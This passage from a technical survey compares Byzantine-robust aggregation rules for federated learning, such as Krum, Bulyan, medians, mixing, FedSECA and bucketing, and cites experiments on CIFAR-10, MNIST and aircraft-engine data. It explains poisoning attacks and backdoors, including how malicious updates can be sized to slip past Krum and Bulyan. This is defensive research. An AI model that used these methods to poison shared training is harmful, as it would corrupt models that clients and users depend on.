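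However, the recorded averages may let part of a spike back in. Suppose that 39 clients take part, f is 9 and a malicious update ranks 25th in the first run of Krum. The update is included in the average of the best 28, but it doesn't win that run or, if the order stays about the same, any of the 18 that follow. The server therefore never removes it, and every recorded average contains at least 1/28 of its spike. With a million parameters, that share could be about 36σ. This case seems to contradict El-Mhamdi and colleagues' proof that multi-Bulyan has strong resilience.

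### When selection helps the attacker

Small shifts in every coordinate get past Bulyan because Krum, which selects updates in the first stage, accepts them. Malicious updates then make up a larger share of the selected set passed to the second stage than of the updates the server received. *A Little Is Enough* reports that if 24% of clients are malicious, they can make up as much as 48% of the selected set. In its tests with 51 clients, the maximum is 12 of 27, or 44%.

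This greatly increases the shift that attackers can safely make. The limit was 0.36σ against the median of all 51 values. Among the 27 selected values, the attackers need only two of the 15 honest clients to send something higher, so the limit rises to about 1.1σ. Krum doesn't reject this shift, because it accepts up to 1.36σ in this setup. The server then averages the three values nearest the median, all of them malicious, and the whole shift reaches the model. This is consistent with Bulyan's theorem, which permits errors of the order of σ in every coordinate.

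Özfatura and colleagues measured how much of the attack got through each stage in their CIFAR-10 tests, where 5 of the 25 clients were malicious:

| Shift in every coordinate | Malicious updates that Bulyan selected | Malicious values that it kept | Accuracy, Bulyan | Accuracy, Multi-Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25σ | 100% | 73% | 47.1% | 55.8% |
| 0.5σ | 100% | 60% | 47.4% | 45.2% |
| 1σ | 100% | 29% | 32.8% | 45.3% |
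| 1.5σ | 0% | 0% | 86.5% | 87.4% |

At 1σ, Bulyan's second stage discarded 71% of the malicious values, yet the model was worse than under Multi-Krum, which discarded none. Multi-Krum averages 18 updates, and five shifted ones move that average by 0.28σ. Bulyan selects 15 updates, and five shifted values move their median by about 0.66σ. The server then keeps the values closest to this displaced median, so many of the values it drops are honest ones on the side opposite the shift.

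A first stage lowers the malicious share only if it removes a larger fraction of the malicious clients than of the honest ones. *FLAegis* (2025) relies on this effect because robust rules work poorly against many attackers. It excludes suspected clients, then combines the remaining updates with a robust rule based on the Fourier transform. According to *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026), recent evidence supports pipelines that filter clients first and then apply a robust rule, although its own pipeline ends with a form of averaging. If the first stage can't detect an attack and excludes honest clients by mistake, such a pipeline has the same problem as Bulyan.

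### Mixing before filtering

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, use distances between whole updates without rejecting any. In nearest-neighbour mixing, the server replaces each update xᵢ with

yᵢ = (sum of the n − f updates nearest to xᵢ, including itself) / (n − f)

and then applies a robust rule, such as the coordinate-wise median, to the mixed updates.

In the example with five clients, each honest client's four nearest updates are the four honest ones, so the honest clients' mixed updates are all (1, 1, 1). The malicious client's mixed update is about (0.98, 1, 3.03). The trimmed mean of the mixed updates is exactly (1, 1, 1). Without mixing, it was slightly too high in the third coordinate.

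Mixing works because any two clients' groups of n − f neighbours have at least n − 2f members in common. The mixed updates of honest clients are therefore much more alike than the originals, which leaves attackers less room between them. If a rule has a robustness ratio of κ, the maximum squared error relative to the honest updates' variance, Allouah and colleagues prove that mixing first gives a ratio of at most

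8f/(n − f) × (κ + 1).

With one malicious client among 1,000, this lowers the median's proven ratio from about 4 to 0.04. With 5 among 50, the ratio rises slightly, from 5.1 to 5.4. The theorem improves the median's guarantee only if fewer than about 9% of clients are malicious, and it never improves the trimmed mean's guarantee.

Mixing helped much more in experiments than these constants suggest. Allouah and colleagues trained a model on MNIST with 13 honest clients, whose data were very uneven, and 4 malicious ones. The table gives each rule's accuracy under the worst of five attacks. Averaging without an attack reached 98%.

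| Rule | Alone | After mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 70.1% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 75.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 79.0% |

Bucketing, which averages random groups of updates instead of neighbours, reached only 36 to 43%. These figures are the highest accuracy at any point in training, so they overstate every method's likely performance, since a server might not stop at the best moment. Mixing didn't always help, and under the small-shift attack it lowered the geometric median's accuracy from 92% to 81%.

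None of the five attacks was a spike in a single coordinate, and mixing appears to make a coordinate-wise rule vulnerable to such a spike. If f colluders send the honest average with a spike of just under σ√d added to one coordinate, their updates are closer to each honest update than the other honest updates are. Every client's average then includes all f malicious updates, so every mixed update contains the same fraction of the spike, f/(n − f). The median can't remove an error that is present in all the values. With 5 malicious clients among 25 and a million parameters, the error after the median would be up to 250σ, compared with 0.3σ without mixing.

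The way a server combines the two tests matters because mixing spreads bad values before they are filtered, while Bulyan keeps each client's values separate until after filtering. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) generalises nearest-neighbour mixing and proposes a version with better theoretical guarantees. Those guarantees again limit the total error, so one coordinate can still have a large error.

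### Testing layer by layer

A defence can also test updates layer by layer, which falls between testing single coordinates and testing the whole update. In *Robust Federated Learning with Attack-Adaptive Aggregation*, Wan and Chen (2021) summarise each layer of the updates separately by the directions in which clients differ. A small neural network then starts from the coordinate-wise median and gives each complete update a weight. The server trains this network on simulated attacks, so it needs its own test data and a good guess at what attackers will do.

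Their argument for testing layers separately is geometric. Suppose a test tolerates a deviation of length ε in each of L layers. The combined deviation can then be as long as √L × ε. A test of the whole update has to tolerate that total, and an attacker could put all of it into one layer. The layer-wise test limits the deviation in that layer to ε, which is smaller by a factor of √L.

This helps only against concentrated attacks. An attacker who deviates by ε in each of L layers still reaches a total deviation of √L × ε, just as HiDRA used the full deviation allowed in every block of a spectral filter.

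Testing each layer separately reduces the size of the spike an attacker can hide, but only to a limited extent. If a model with a million parameters has 20 equal layers, the largest spike that a lone attacker can hide falls from 1,000σ to about 224σ. The limit is much lower in small layers, at only 10σ for a layer with 100 parameters. More tests also mean more false alarms. If each of 20 independent tests wrongly flags 1% of honest clients, about 18% of honest clients will fail at least one, so a server that rejects clients for a single suspicious layer needs looser thresholds.

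A server can also filter each layer separately instead of rejecting whole clients. *Improving (α, f)-Byzantine Resilience in Federated Learning via layerwise aggregation* (2025) applies Krum, the medoid and Bulyan to each layer and replaces Euclidean distance with cosine distance. With layer-wise Krum, the combined update may contain layers from different clients that were not trained together. On uneven data from EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, Krum with cosine distance reached 94.4% accuracy when applied to whole updates and 94.3% when applied layer by layer, although the layer-wise version had a lower loss. Most of the benefit in this test seems to come from the change of distance.

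LASA, from *Achieving Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning via Layer-Adaptive Sparsified Model Aggregation* (2024), sets part of each update to zero, then combines the rest with a filter that adapts to each layer. In tests on uneven data with 5 to 30% malicious clients, it was more accurate and more stable than SignGuard.

*Heterogeneity-Oblivious Robust Federated Learning* (2025) goes further and combines only two parts of the network, the first feature layer and the final classifier, which clients send as small LoRA matrices. Attackers then can't poison the other layers through the server. In the paper's tests, where clients differed greatly, this improved robustness and accuracy. But many of the sensitive coordinates that Özfatura and colleagues attacked were in the last layer, which this defence still shares.

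### Electing a sign for each coordinate

Benjamin, Asokan and colleagues (2024), in *FedSECA*, use whole updates to decide how much each client's vote counts, and then filter single values by their sign. The server:

1. compares the signs of every pair of updates and counts the pair as agreeing if more than half of their signs match;
2. gives each client a weight equal to the share of clients it agrees with minus the share it disagrees with, or zero if this is negative;
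3. elects a sign for each coordinate by a vote with these weights;
4. shortens every update that is longer than the median length;
5. limits each value to the median size in its coordinate;
6. keeps only the 10% of values that were largest in each client's original update;
7. averages, in each coordinate, the remaining values that have the elected sign.

An optional last step adds momentum on the server.

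If three honest clients agree with one another and two malicious ones send the opposite signs, each honest client gets a weight of 3/5 − 2/5 = 0.2 and each malicious one gets zero. However, an update counts as fully agreeing with the others if it matches them in just over half of its signs, so small shifts can easily pass this test. FedSECA relies on its later steps to stop them.

Benjamin and colleagues removed one step at a time in tests on CIFAR-10. They measured the F1 score, which accounts for uneven class sizes and has a maximum of 1.

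| Step removed | Attack | Score with the step | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client weights | Inner-product manipulation | 0.82 | 0.02 |
| Length limit | Enlarged updates | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| Limit on single values | Enlarged updates | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Removal of small values | *A Little Is Enough* | 0.72 | 0.02 |

A test of whole updates stops one attack and a filter on single values stops another, which is good evidence for combining the two levels. Enlarged updates need limits at both levels. A length limit alone is a weak defence against small shifts, because it shortens a malicious change without altering its direction. In tests by Özfatura and colleagues, centred clipping shortened shifts of 1.5σ, but accuracy still fell to 50%.

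The main comparison covered ten other robust rules and seven attacks, with two malicious clients in each test. The tests used five clients in total for CIFAR-10, seven for EuroSAT (satellite images) and six for FedISIC (skin lesions). The table shows some of the rules, with their scores under the attack that lowered their scores most.

| Rule | CIFAR-10, worst attack | EuroSAT, worst attack | FedISIC, worst attack | FedISIC, no attack |
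|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedSECA | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| FL-Detector | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.66 |
| Huber loss | 0.02 | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| Krum | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.72 |
| Geometric median (RFA) | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.67 |
| Plain averaging | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.77 |

FedSECA was the only rule that never collapsed. On CIFAR-10, each of the other ten fell to a score of 0.02 under at least one attack. But on skin lesions, FedSECA scored a third lower than plain averaging did without an attack. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that FedSECA removes fine details that the model needs to tell similar lesions apart.

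The tests also put the older rules at an unusually large disadvantage. Krum's guarantee requires seven clients for two attackers, and only the EuroSAT test had that many. Bulyan, which would have needed eleven, was not in the comparison. Two attackers among five clients can make even a correctly set trimmed mean return the most extreme of the three honest values, about 0.85σ from their average. In a larger test with 64 clients and evenly distributed data, FedSECA still worked when 48% of clients were malicious.

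None of the seven attacks was designed against FedSECA, and none was a backdoor with a trigger. Step 6 may let such a backdoor through. In a coordinate that honest clients hardly change, the server discards their small values, and if the elected sign is the one the attackers want, it averages only the malicious values that remain. The limit in step 5 keeps each resulting change small, but Neurotoxin backdoors use these coordinates and can build up over many rounds.

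### Attacks built to pass both tests

Özfatura and colleagues designed their hybrid sparse attack to pass both kinds of filter, even if the attacker does not know which one the server uses. The attack shifts most coordinates slightly and a few sensitive ones by 1.5σ.

They chose 1.5σ with the help of Chebyshev's inequality, which states that at most 1/z² of any set of values lie more than z standard deviations from the mean. At z = √2, that is up to half the values, so one slightly beyond √2σ might still look ordinary. But the inequality is very loose for typical data. If honest values are normally distributed, only about 13% lie more than 1.5σ from the mean.

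In a dynamic version of the attack, the attackers adjust the small shift every round, increasing it until the malicious update is as far from the honest ones, on average, as the most remote honest update is from the others. In the paper's tests with uneven client data, accuracy fell as low as 9.2%, which is no better than guessing among ten classes.

Bulyan blocks the original spike, but its second stage adds little against a 1.5σ shift. By a rough calculation for 5 malicious clients among 25, Bulyan reduces that shift to about 0.5σ, while Multi-Krum's averaging alone would reduce it to 0.42σ. Bulyan barely reduces the 0.25σ shifts in the other coordinates, whereas Multi-Krum dilutes them to 0.07σ.

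A layer-wise test might catch part of this attack. The attackers change the weights that the pruning method selects, plus every batch-normalisation parameter and every bias, because networks are especially sensitive to these. The batch-normalisation and bias groups are small, but the attack shifts every parameter in them by 1.5σ, more than the 1.25σ that Krum accepts in this setup. A server that ran Krum on each group separately should therefore reject the malicious versions. GAS, one of the eight defences tested, divides coordinates at random, which scatters these parameters among thousands of others. The attackers could respond to a layer-wise test by reducing the shift in those layers to just under 1.25σ.

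## Which family does better in direct comparisons, and what does uneven client data change?

Most of the formulas so far assume that honest clients' updates differ only by random noise. In practice, they often also differ because the clients have different data. For example, a phone's data reflect one person's habits, and a hospital's data come from the patients of one region. A filter that discards unusual values or unusual clients may therefore discard something the model needs to learn.

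### How a filter erases rare knowledge

Suppose ten honest hospitals train a classifier, and only three have patients with a certain rare disease. One parameter matters only for recognising that disease, so those three send 1 for it and the other seven send 0. For the rules that compare whole updates, assume the updates differ only in this parameter.

| Rule | Output |
|---|---|
| Mean | 0.3 |
| Trimmed mean, f = 1 | 0.25 |
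| Multi-Krum, averaging 9 updates | 0.22 |
| Trimmed mean, f = 3 | 0 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0 |
| Geometric median | 0 |
| Krum | 0 |

The median returns 0 in every round, so the model never learns to recognise the disease, even though nobody has attacked it. Both families contain rules that erase the change and rules that keep most of it. The difference depends on how many clients' values each rule includes in its result. The trimmed mean loses the change completely when the server prepares for three attackers.

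In a real model, honest updates differ in many parameters, which hurts Krum more than the example suggests. Each step then suits only one client's data. Tripathi and colleagues point out that when honest clients form several groups, Krum may switch groups from round to round or pick an attacker's update that lies between the groups.

### More room for attackers

Every limit on an attacker in the earlier formulas is a multiple of σ, and uneven data increases σ. If random noise alone gives honest values a standard deviation of 0.01, and differences between the clients' data add a standard deviation of 0.03, the total is about 0.032. An attacker can then move the median about three times as far as before, or add a spike about three times as large without Krum rejecting the update.

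Momentum, which cancels only the random noise, hardly helps: with β = 0.9, the total spread falls by only 5%.

No defence can remove this problem entirely. Let G² be an upper limit on how far honest clients' gradients lie from their average, measured as a mean squared distance, and let a be the malicious share. According to a theorem cited by Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, no algorithm can guarantee that the squared length of the final gradient falls below

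aG²/4.

If a tenth of the clients are malicious, this limit is G²/40. More rounds or larger batches don't lower it, because neither makes the clients' data more alike.

Uneven data allows an attack in which every update is genuine. In the mimic attack, all malicious clients copy the update of one honest client, which gives that client's data far too much weight. Krum is especially vulnerable because the copies are at distance zero from one another. With 7 malicious clients among 20, Krum scores each update by summing the distances to its 11 nearest neighbours. Seven of those distances are zero for the copied update, so Krum will usually select it.

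Wang and colleagues tested this on MNIST after sorting half of the training data by label before distributing it, so that each client received mostly a few digits. Krum's accuracy averaged 65%, with a standard deviation of 48 points between runs, which means training collapsed in some of them. The coordinate-wise median reached 92%, and the trimmed mean and geometric median both reached 94%.

### Bucketing

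In 2022, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proposed bucketing as a remedy for uneven client data. In each round, the server randomly divides the clients into buckets of s, averages the updates within each bucket and applies a robust rule to the averages. Averaging reduces the variance between honest inputs to about 1/s of its former value.

In the hospital example with s = 2, there are five buckets. If the three hospitals with the rare disease land in different buckets, the bucket averages are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, and the median is 0.5. If two of them share a bucket, the median is 0. The first case has probability 2/3, so over many rounds the median averages 0.33, which is close to the true mean of 0.3, whereas without bucketing it was always 0.

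The drawback of bucketing is that one malicious client corrupts the average of its whole bucket. Four attackers among ten clients are still a minority when the median is taken over individual updates, but with buckets of two, three attackers in different buckets control three of the five averages. More generally, Wang and colleagues state that if a robust rule tolerates up to half the clients being malicious, buckets of two lower that limit to a quarter in the worst case.

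The MNIST tests match this closely. With 20 clients, the older rules failed under bucketing with more than four attackers, but withstood at least six without it. Five attackers can spoil half of the ten buckets. Nearest-neighbour mixing kept accuracy high with nine attackers, but it too failed when more than 80% of the data was sorted by label.

In a large federation the worst case is unlikely, but random shuffling doesn't help much. If 30% of clients are malicious, about 51% of buckets of two contain at least one of them, and at 40% the figure is 64%. This may explain a result in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2025), which used MNIST and 200 clients, up to 40% of them malicious. Under a combination of two attacks, the geometric median lost more than 31% of its accuracy when the data became more uneven, with or without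 bucketing. Centred clipping diverged in both cases.

Bucketing is therefore a remedy for federations with uneven data and few attackers.

### Accuracy with 1,000 clients and no attack

Shejwalkar and colleagues measured what each rule costs when nobody attacks. They distributed CIFAR-10 unevenly among 1,000 clients and compared the accuracy of the resulting models:

| Rule | Family | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
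| Plain averaging | none | 86.6% |
| Trimmed mean | dimension-wise | 86.6% |
| Coordinate-wise median | dimension-wise | 84.2% |
| Sign voting | dimension-wise | 35.1% |
| Multi-Krum | vector-wise | 86.2% |
| DnC | vector-wise | 86.1% |
| Geometric median (RFA) | vector-wise | 84.6% |
| Bulyan | both | 81.1% |
| Krum | vector-wise | 46.9% |
| Norm-bounding | vector-wise scaling | 86.6% |

The best rules of the two families are 0.4 points apart, but Krum is 39 points behind Multi-Krum within the vector-wise family, and sign voting is more than 51 points behind the trimmed mean within the dimension-wise family. The order broadly follows the hospital example, with rules that average most clients' updates losing almost nothing, medians losing about two points, and rules that return a single client's update losing almost half the accuracy. Sign voting is also hurt by ignoring the size of the change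 each client proposes for a parameter.

Shejwalkar and colleagues then attacked plain averaging at the malicious shares they consider realistic for large systems:

| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

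They conclude that even averaging is highly robust in practice. That is fair for data poisoning but too favourable for model poisoning, which lowered accuracy by nine or ten points on two of the datasets with one malicious client in 10,000. The attack still falls well short of the total control that Blanchard and colleagues proved possible, probably because so few malicious clients rarely take part. If 0.01% of clients are malicious and each round uses 50 clients, a malicious update arrives once every 200 rounds on average, and honest clients can repair much of the damage in between.

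Robust rules close most of the remaining gap, since even a malicious share of 1%, ten to a hundred times realistic shares, hardly affected them in most settings. The choice between the two families therefore matters little for large systems. A provider with a million phones risks more by using a rule that handles uneven data badly than by choosing the wrong family.

### Why norm-bounding is enough against few attackers

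Shejwalkar and colleagues also found that norm-bounding was as effective as the more sophisticated rules at protecting models. Norm-bounding doesn't discard any client's update, so knowledge from only a few clients is preserved, and a simple calculation shows how much harm it lets through.

After clipping, no malicious update is longer than the threshold τ. If a share a of clients is malicious, together they can move the average by at most aτ. Suppose that honest updates have a typical length of τ, but their average has a length of only rτ because they partly cancel. The attackers reverse the step if

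a > r/(1 + r).

With r = 0.2, an attacker needs about 17% of the clients to reverse the step. Controlling 1% of them shortens the step by about 5%, while controlling one hospital out of ten shortens it by more than half. Uneven data makes honest updates cancel each other out more, which lowers r. With r = 0.05, an attacker needs just under 5% of the clients to reverse the step.

Norm-bounding works well when attackers are rare but gets steadily weaker as their share grows. The trimmed mean and Multi-Krum also let more of an attack through as that share grows, but they can completely remove a conspicuous one.

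Small federations are at the unfavourable end of this scale, but Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that they face little danger. In their tests with such federations, data poisoning was completely ineffective even against averaging. They consider model poisoning unlikely because banks and hospitals are bound by contracts and run professionally maintained software. These safeguards are reasons to expect fewer attacks, but they don't limit the damage if one member is compromised.

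### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies mostly test the higher shares that matter for such federations. Tripathi and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 so unevenly among 100 clients that some had only a few of the ten classes. The server selected ten clients per round, and the model had about 10,000 parameters. They report accuracy averaged over all training rounds, so the early rounds make their figures lower than a finished model's would be.

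Wang and colleagues tested clients that had moderately to strongly uneven data and used momentum. Their own rule, TQ, averages all updates within a certain distance of its current estimate, ignores the rest, and repeats this ten times. It uses coordinate-wise medians to help set the distance. Shome and Eiers, who developed CRAFT, tested evenly distributed data with 36% of the clients malicious.

Parsa and colleagues' defence, FedLAW, learns a weight for each client along with the model. The server sends out a tentative model, collects the clients' losses and gradients on it, and shifts weight towards clients whose updates lower the combined loss. It sets the lowest weights to zero. The remaining clients don't all get the same weight, because removing suspect clients can leave some kinds of data underrepresented.

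The table shows results from these four studies, chosen to cover different attacks. The "steering" attack imitates the main directions in which honest updates vary. In the version of inner-product manipulation that Wang and colleagues used, each malicious update is seven times as long as the honest average. The original form of bit-flipping reverses the sign of a client's gradient.

| Study | Data | Malicious clients | Attack | Median | Trimmed mean | Krum | Winner |
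|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tripathi and colleagues | CIFAR-10, very uneven | none | none | 48.0% | 55.2% | 26.8% | Geometric median, 57.8% |
| Tripathi and colleagues | CIFAR-10, very uneven | 2 of 10 | Min-Max | 45.4% | 51.8% | 26.4% | Geometric median, 56.4% |
| Tripathi and colleagues | CIFAR-10, very uneven | 2 of 10 | Steering | 35.7% | 45.2% | 26.4% | DnC, 51.1% |
| Wang and colleagues | MNIST, 70% sorted by label | 6 of 20 | Inner-product manipulation | 9.2% | 15.5% | 90.3% | TQ, 95.8% |
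| Wang and colleagues | MNIST, 70% sorted by label | 6 of 20 | Bit-flipping | 36.0% | 10.3% | 10.2% | TQ, 93.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 40% sorted by label | 4 of 25 | *A Little Is Enough* | 57.8% | 66.7% | 39.9% | Huber rule, 70.7% |
| Shome and Eiers | CIFAR-10, even | 9 of 25 | Inner-product manipulation | 14.0% | 10.0% | 48.0% | CRAFT, 54.1% |
| Shome and Eiers | Fashion-MNIST, even | 9 of 25 | Min-Max | 76.3% | 46.5% | 10.0% | CRAFT, 86.5% |
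| Parsa and colleagues | CIFAR-10, uneven | 80 of 200 | Wrong labels | 62.2% or less | 62.2% or less | 62.2% or less | FedLAW, 70.5% |

In the last row, Bulyan did best of the older rules, with 62.2%, even though its guarantee requires 323 clients to cover 80 attackers.

TQ, CRAFT and FedLAW each won in the study that introduced them, but one would expect that even if they were not the best rules in general. FedSECA's wins need the same caution. Tripathi and colleagues, by contrast, openly report that their own method reached 44.5% without an attack, behind the median.

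### What is due to Krum alone

In tests by Tripathi and colleagues, Krum's accuracy was between 26 and 28% both without an attack and under all six attacks, so the attacks made almost no difference. The low accuracy comes from uneven client data and from using one client's update at a time, as it did with 1,000 clients.

Multi-Krum uses the same distances as Krum and reached 51.7% without an attack. It never fell below 47%, and it beat the coordinate-wise median in every test. The geometric median, another vector-wise rule, did best in six of the seven tests. So a study's report that Krum did worse than the coordinate-wise median is weak evidence about vector-wise filtering in general.

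Other vector-wise rules differ in accuracy by equally large margins. Wang and colleagues prove that centred clipping is equivalent to a rule based on the Huber loss, a standard tool of robust statistics. Both shorten a distant update to a fixed length but still count it, whereas TQ drops it. With 5 attackers among 20 clients and half of the MNIST data sorted by label, inner-product manipulation reduced the Huber rule to 32% accuracy, while TQ reached 96%. Under the small shifts of *A Little Is Enough*, the Huber rule did slightly better than TQ, at 95.9% to 95.0%. Dropping distant updates helps when malicious updates are long, but makes little difference when they look like honest ones.

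### What depends on the attack

Shome and Eiers tested Krum and the median against six attacks on three datasets, with data spread evenly across clients. Each did better in nine of the 18 settings, although in two of them both failed completely. Krum was far better against PoisonedFL, with 57% accuracy against the median's 14% on CIFAR-10. The median was far better on Fashion-MNIST against Min-Max and the closely related Min-Sum, where Krum was no better than guessing. This makes sense because Krum selects updates only by how close they are to each other, and both attacks keep malicious updates close to the honest ones.

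DnC, which filters whole updates using their direction of greatest variance, did better than both in 15 of the 18 settings. In this comparison, the kind of evidence used for filtering mattered more than whether the server removed values or clients. However, DnC had an advantage because it was told how many attackers there were.

There is one result that looks like a real difference between the families. Wang and colleagues used inner-product manipulation with 6 malicious clients among 20 and sorted more and more of the MNIST data by label:

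| Rule | 50% sorted | 60% sorted | 70% sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | 86.8% | 52.8% | 9.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 75.4% | 75.0% | 15.5% |
| Krum | 93.8% | 93.6% | 90.3% |
| Geometric median | 91.1% | 90.9% | 88.0% |

The attack puts 30% of the values in each coordinate on the harmful side, which can move the median by up to about 0.57σ if honest values are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. As client data become more uneven, σ grows, and this shift exceeds the true gradient in more coordinates. The malicious updates are easier to detect as whole vectors, because they are unusually long and all point the same way.

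But the advantage didn't hold in other tests. On CIFAR-10, with 4 attackers among 25 and 40% of the data sorted, the same kind of attack left the geometric median at 55%, the coordinate-wise median at 51%, the trimmed mean at 47% and Krum at 46%. Under bit-flipping on MNIST, with six attackers and half the data sorted, the coordinate-wise median reached 91%, against 50% for Krum and less than 10% for the geometric median.

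### What depends on the settings

Some apparent differences between rules come from how the experimenters configured them. In tests by Shome and Eiers, inner-product manipulation on Fashion-MNIST reduced the trimmed mean to 10% accuracy, the same as plain averaging, while the median kept 80%. If a server drops the nine highest and nine lowest of 25 values, the remaining values are within the honest range, whatever nine attackers send. The trimmed mean's low accuracy therefore suggests that the server trimmed fewer than nine values from each end.

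The clearest case is *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (Mitra, Nipu and colleagues, 2026), which trained a small model to predict how many cycles an aircraft engine has left before it fails. Four clients, representing airlines, each held simulated data on 50 engines. Two clients had engines with one type of fault, and the other two had engines with two types. The first four rows below give the prediction error in cycles and the last two give a backdoor's success rate, so lower is better in every row.

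| Test | Averaging | Trimmed mean | Median | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 clients, no attack | 16.6 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 18.7 |
| 1 of 4 sends its update times −10 | 84.0 | 25.8 | 25.8 | 23.8 |
| 2 of 4 do so | 84.0 | 84.0 | 84.0 | 24.0 |
| 2 of 6 do so | 84.0 | 84.0 | 37.3 | 20.6 |
| 1 of 4 plants a backdoor | 94.9% | 49.8% | 49.8% | 6.4% |
| 1 of 6 plants a backdoor | 45.8% | 18.2% | 11.6% | 3.4% |

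With four clients, a trimmed mean that drops one value from each end is the same as the median, because both average the middle two values. A comparison with four clients therefore can't show a difference between them.

With six clients, the trimmed mean and the median differ, and the median looks much better against two attackers. But the server was still trimming only one value from each end. If it had trimmed two, it would again have averaged the middle two values, which is the median. The gap between 84.0 and 37.3 is therefore due entirely to underestimating f, the number of attackers.

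Mitra and colleagues emphasise that Krum was the only rule to withstand two attackers among four clients. It did so largely because each attacker multiplied its own honest update by −10, which put the two malicious updates far apart. With four clients and f set to 1, Krum scores each update by the distance to its single nearest neighbour. If the attackers had sent identical updates, both would have scored zero, and Krum would have picked one of them. No majority-based rule is guaranteed to work when half the clients are malicious.

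Krum's result against the backdoor is more impressive, because the attacker trained on poisoned data and sent an update of ordinary size. The result also held with six clients, a setting in which Krum's guarantee against one attacker applies. On a harder dataset with six operating conditions, the backdoor succeeded 16% of the time under Krum and 93% under the median. However, the attacker did not try to get past Krum, and Mitra and colleagues warn that an attack confined to a few critical layers probably would. In Dim-Krum's tests on text, looking at a few coordinates worked better, so neither family is better against backdoors in general either.

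Without an attack, Krum's error was 18.7 cycles, slightly worse than the 17.9 that clients averaged by training alone, so they gained nothing from joining the federation. With one untargeted attacker, four of five runs ended with an error near 19, but the fifth ended near 41 because Krum settled on an honest client whose model fitted the other clients' engines badly.

The study also qualifies the finding by Shejwalkar and colleagues that data poisoning is harmless in small federations. When one of four clients swapped the labels of healthy engines with those of engines close to failure, the error under averaging rose from 16.6 to 28.7 cycles. With one such client among six, it rose only from 16.5 to 18.6.

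### Keeping part of the model private

Mitra and colleagues also tried to handle uneven data on the client side, using a method called FedRep. The clients share only the layers that extract features from the sensor readings, and each keeps its own final layers, fitted to its own engines. Without an attack, FedRep closed about 70% of the gap between training alone and training on everyone's pooled data, while plain averaging closed none of it.

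FedRep didn't protect the honest clients from the backdoor because the poison was in the shared layers. The backdoor still succeeded 63% of the time on average. When the server used Krum to combine those layers, the rate fell to 2.8%, but the prediction error under attack rose from 15.8 to 17.6 cycles because Krum still updated the shared layers from one client at a time. Mitra and colleagues did not test FedRep with Multi-Krum, which would have kept more of what the clients had learned.

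## What does each kind of filtering cost, and can it run on encrypted updates?

With four airlines and a small model, any of these rules runs almost instantly. As the number of clients and parameters grows, the running times of dimension-wise and vector-wise filtering increase at different rates.

A server can compute the median or trimmed mean by sorting the n values in each of d coordinates, which takes on the order of dn log n comparisons. Krum needs the distance between every pair of updates, which takes dn(n − 1)/2 multiplications, or on the order of dn². With ten clients, sorting takes about 33 comparisons per coordinate and Krum takes 45 multiplications, so the difference hardly matters. With 1,000 clients, sorting takes about 10,000 comparisons per coordinate and Krum takes about 500,000 multiplications. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*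 (2018) describes the median and trimmed mean as computationally fast.

Some vector-wise rules avoid pairwise distances. Norm-bounding needs one length per update, and the geometric median needs n distances in each of its few repetitions, so the computation for both grows only with dn. In *Dimensionality Reduction for Robust Federated Learning*, Zuo, Li and colleagues (2026) timed aggregation with 50 clients on CIFAR-10. One aggregation took about 8 seconds with Krum, which uses pairwise distances, and 0.9 to 2.4 seconds with the geometric median.

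Dimension-wise rules are also easier to split over several machines, because servers that each hold a slice of the coordinates never need to communicate. Krum uses distances between updates, so its servers do have to communicate, but none has to hold a whole update. A squared distance is a sum over coordinates, so each server can add up its own part and share only a subtotal for each pair of clients. With 50 clients, that is 1,225 numbers per server, regardless of the model's size. The geometric median requires servers to exchange subtotals in every iteration.

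### When the server must not see the updates

All of this assumes that the server can read every update, which is a privacy risk. *SABLE* (Choffrut, Sirdey and colleagues, 2023) notes that a server can sometimes reconstruct all of a client's training data from its gradients. The usual protection is secure aggregation, in which clients add random masks that cancel out in the sum. The server learns only the sum, which is enough to compute the mean.

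Linear operations aren't enough for either kind of filtering, because the median requires comparing values and Krum requires comparing distances. *Efficient Byzantine-Robust and Provably Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024) notes that almost all privacy mechanisms support only linear operations, while robust rules are often non-linear.

One compromise is to sum updates securely within random groups of clients, then apply a robust rule to the unencrypted group averages. *GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, SHARE, that does this. This approach amounts to bucketing and has the same weakness, since one malicious client spoils its whole group's average.

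Secure two-party computation allows more. Each client splits every value into two random-looking shares that add up to it, such as 7 = 5,012 + (−5,005), and sends one share to each of two servers. (In practice, the servers calculate modulo a large number such as 2⁶⁴, so that a single share reveals nothing.) As long as the servers don't collude, neither learns the value. The cost of a calculation depends on the operations it needs:

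- **Addition and subtraction** are nearly free, because each server adds or subtracts its own shares.
- **Multiplication** requires communication. The product (a₁ + a₂)(b₁ + b₂) contains the terms a₁b₂ and a₂b₁, and neither server holds both factors of either term.
- **Comparison** costs more. The servers first have to convert the shares into a form that they can process bit by bit.

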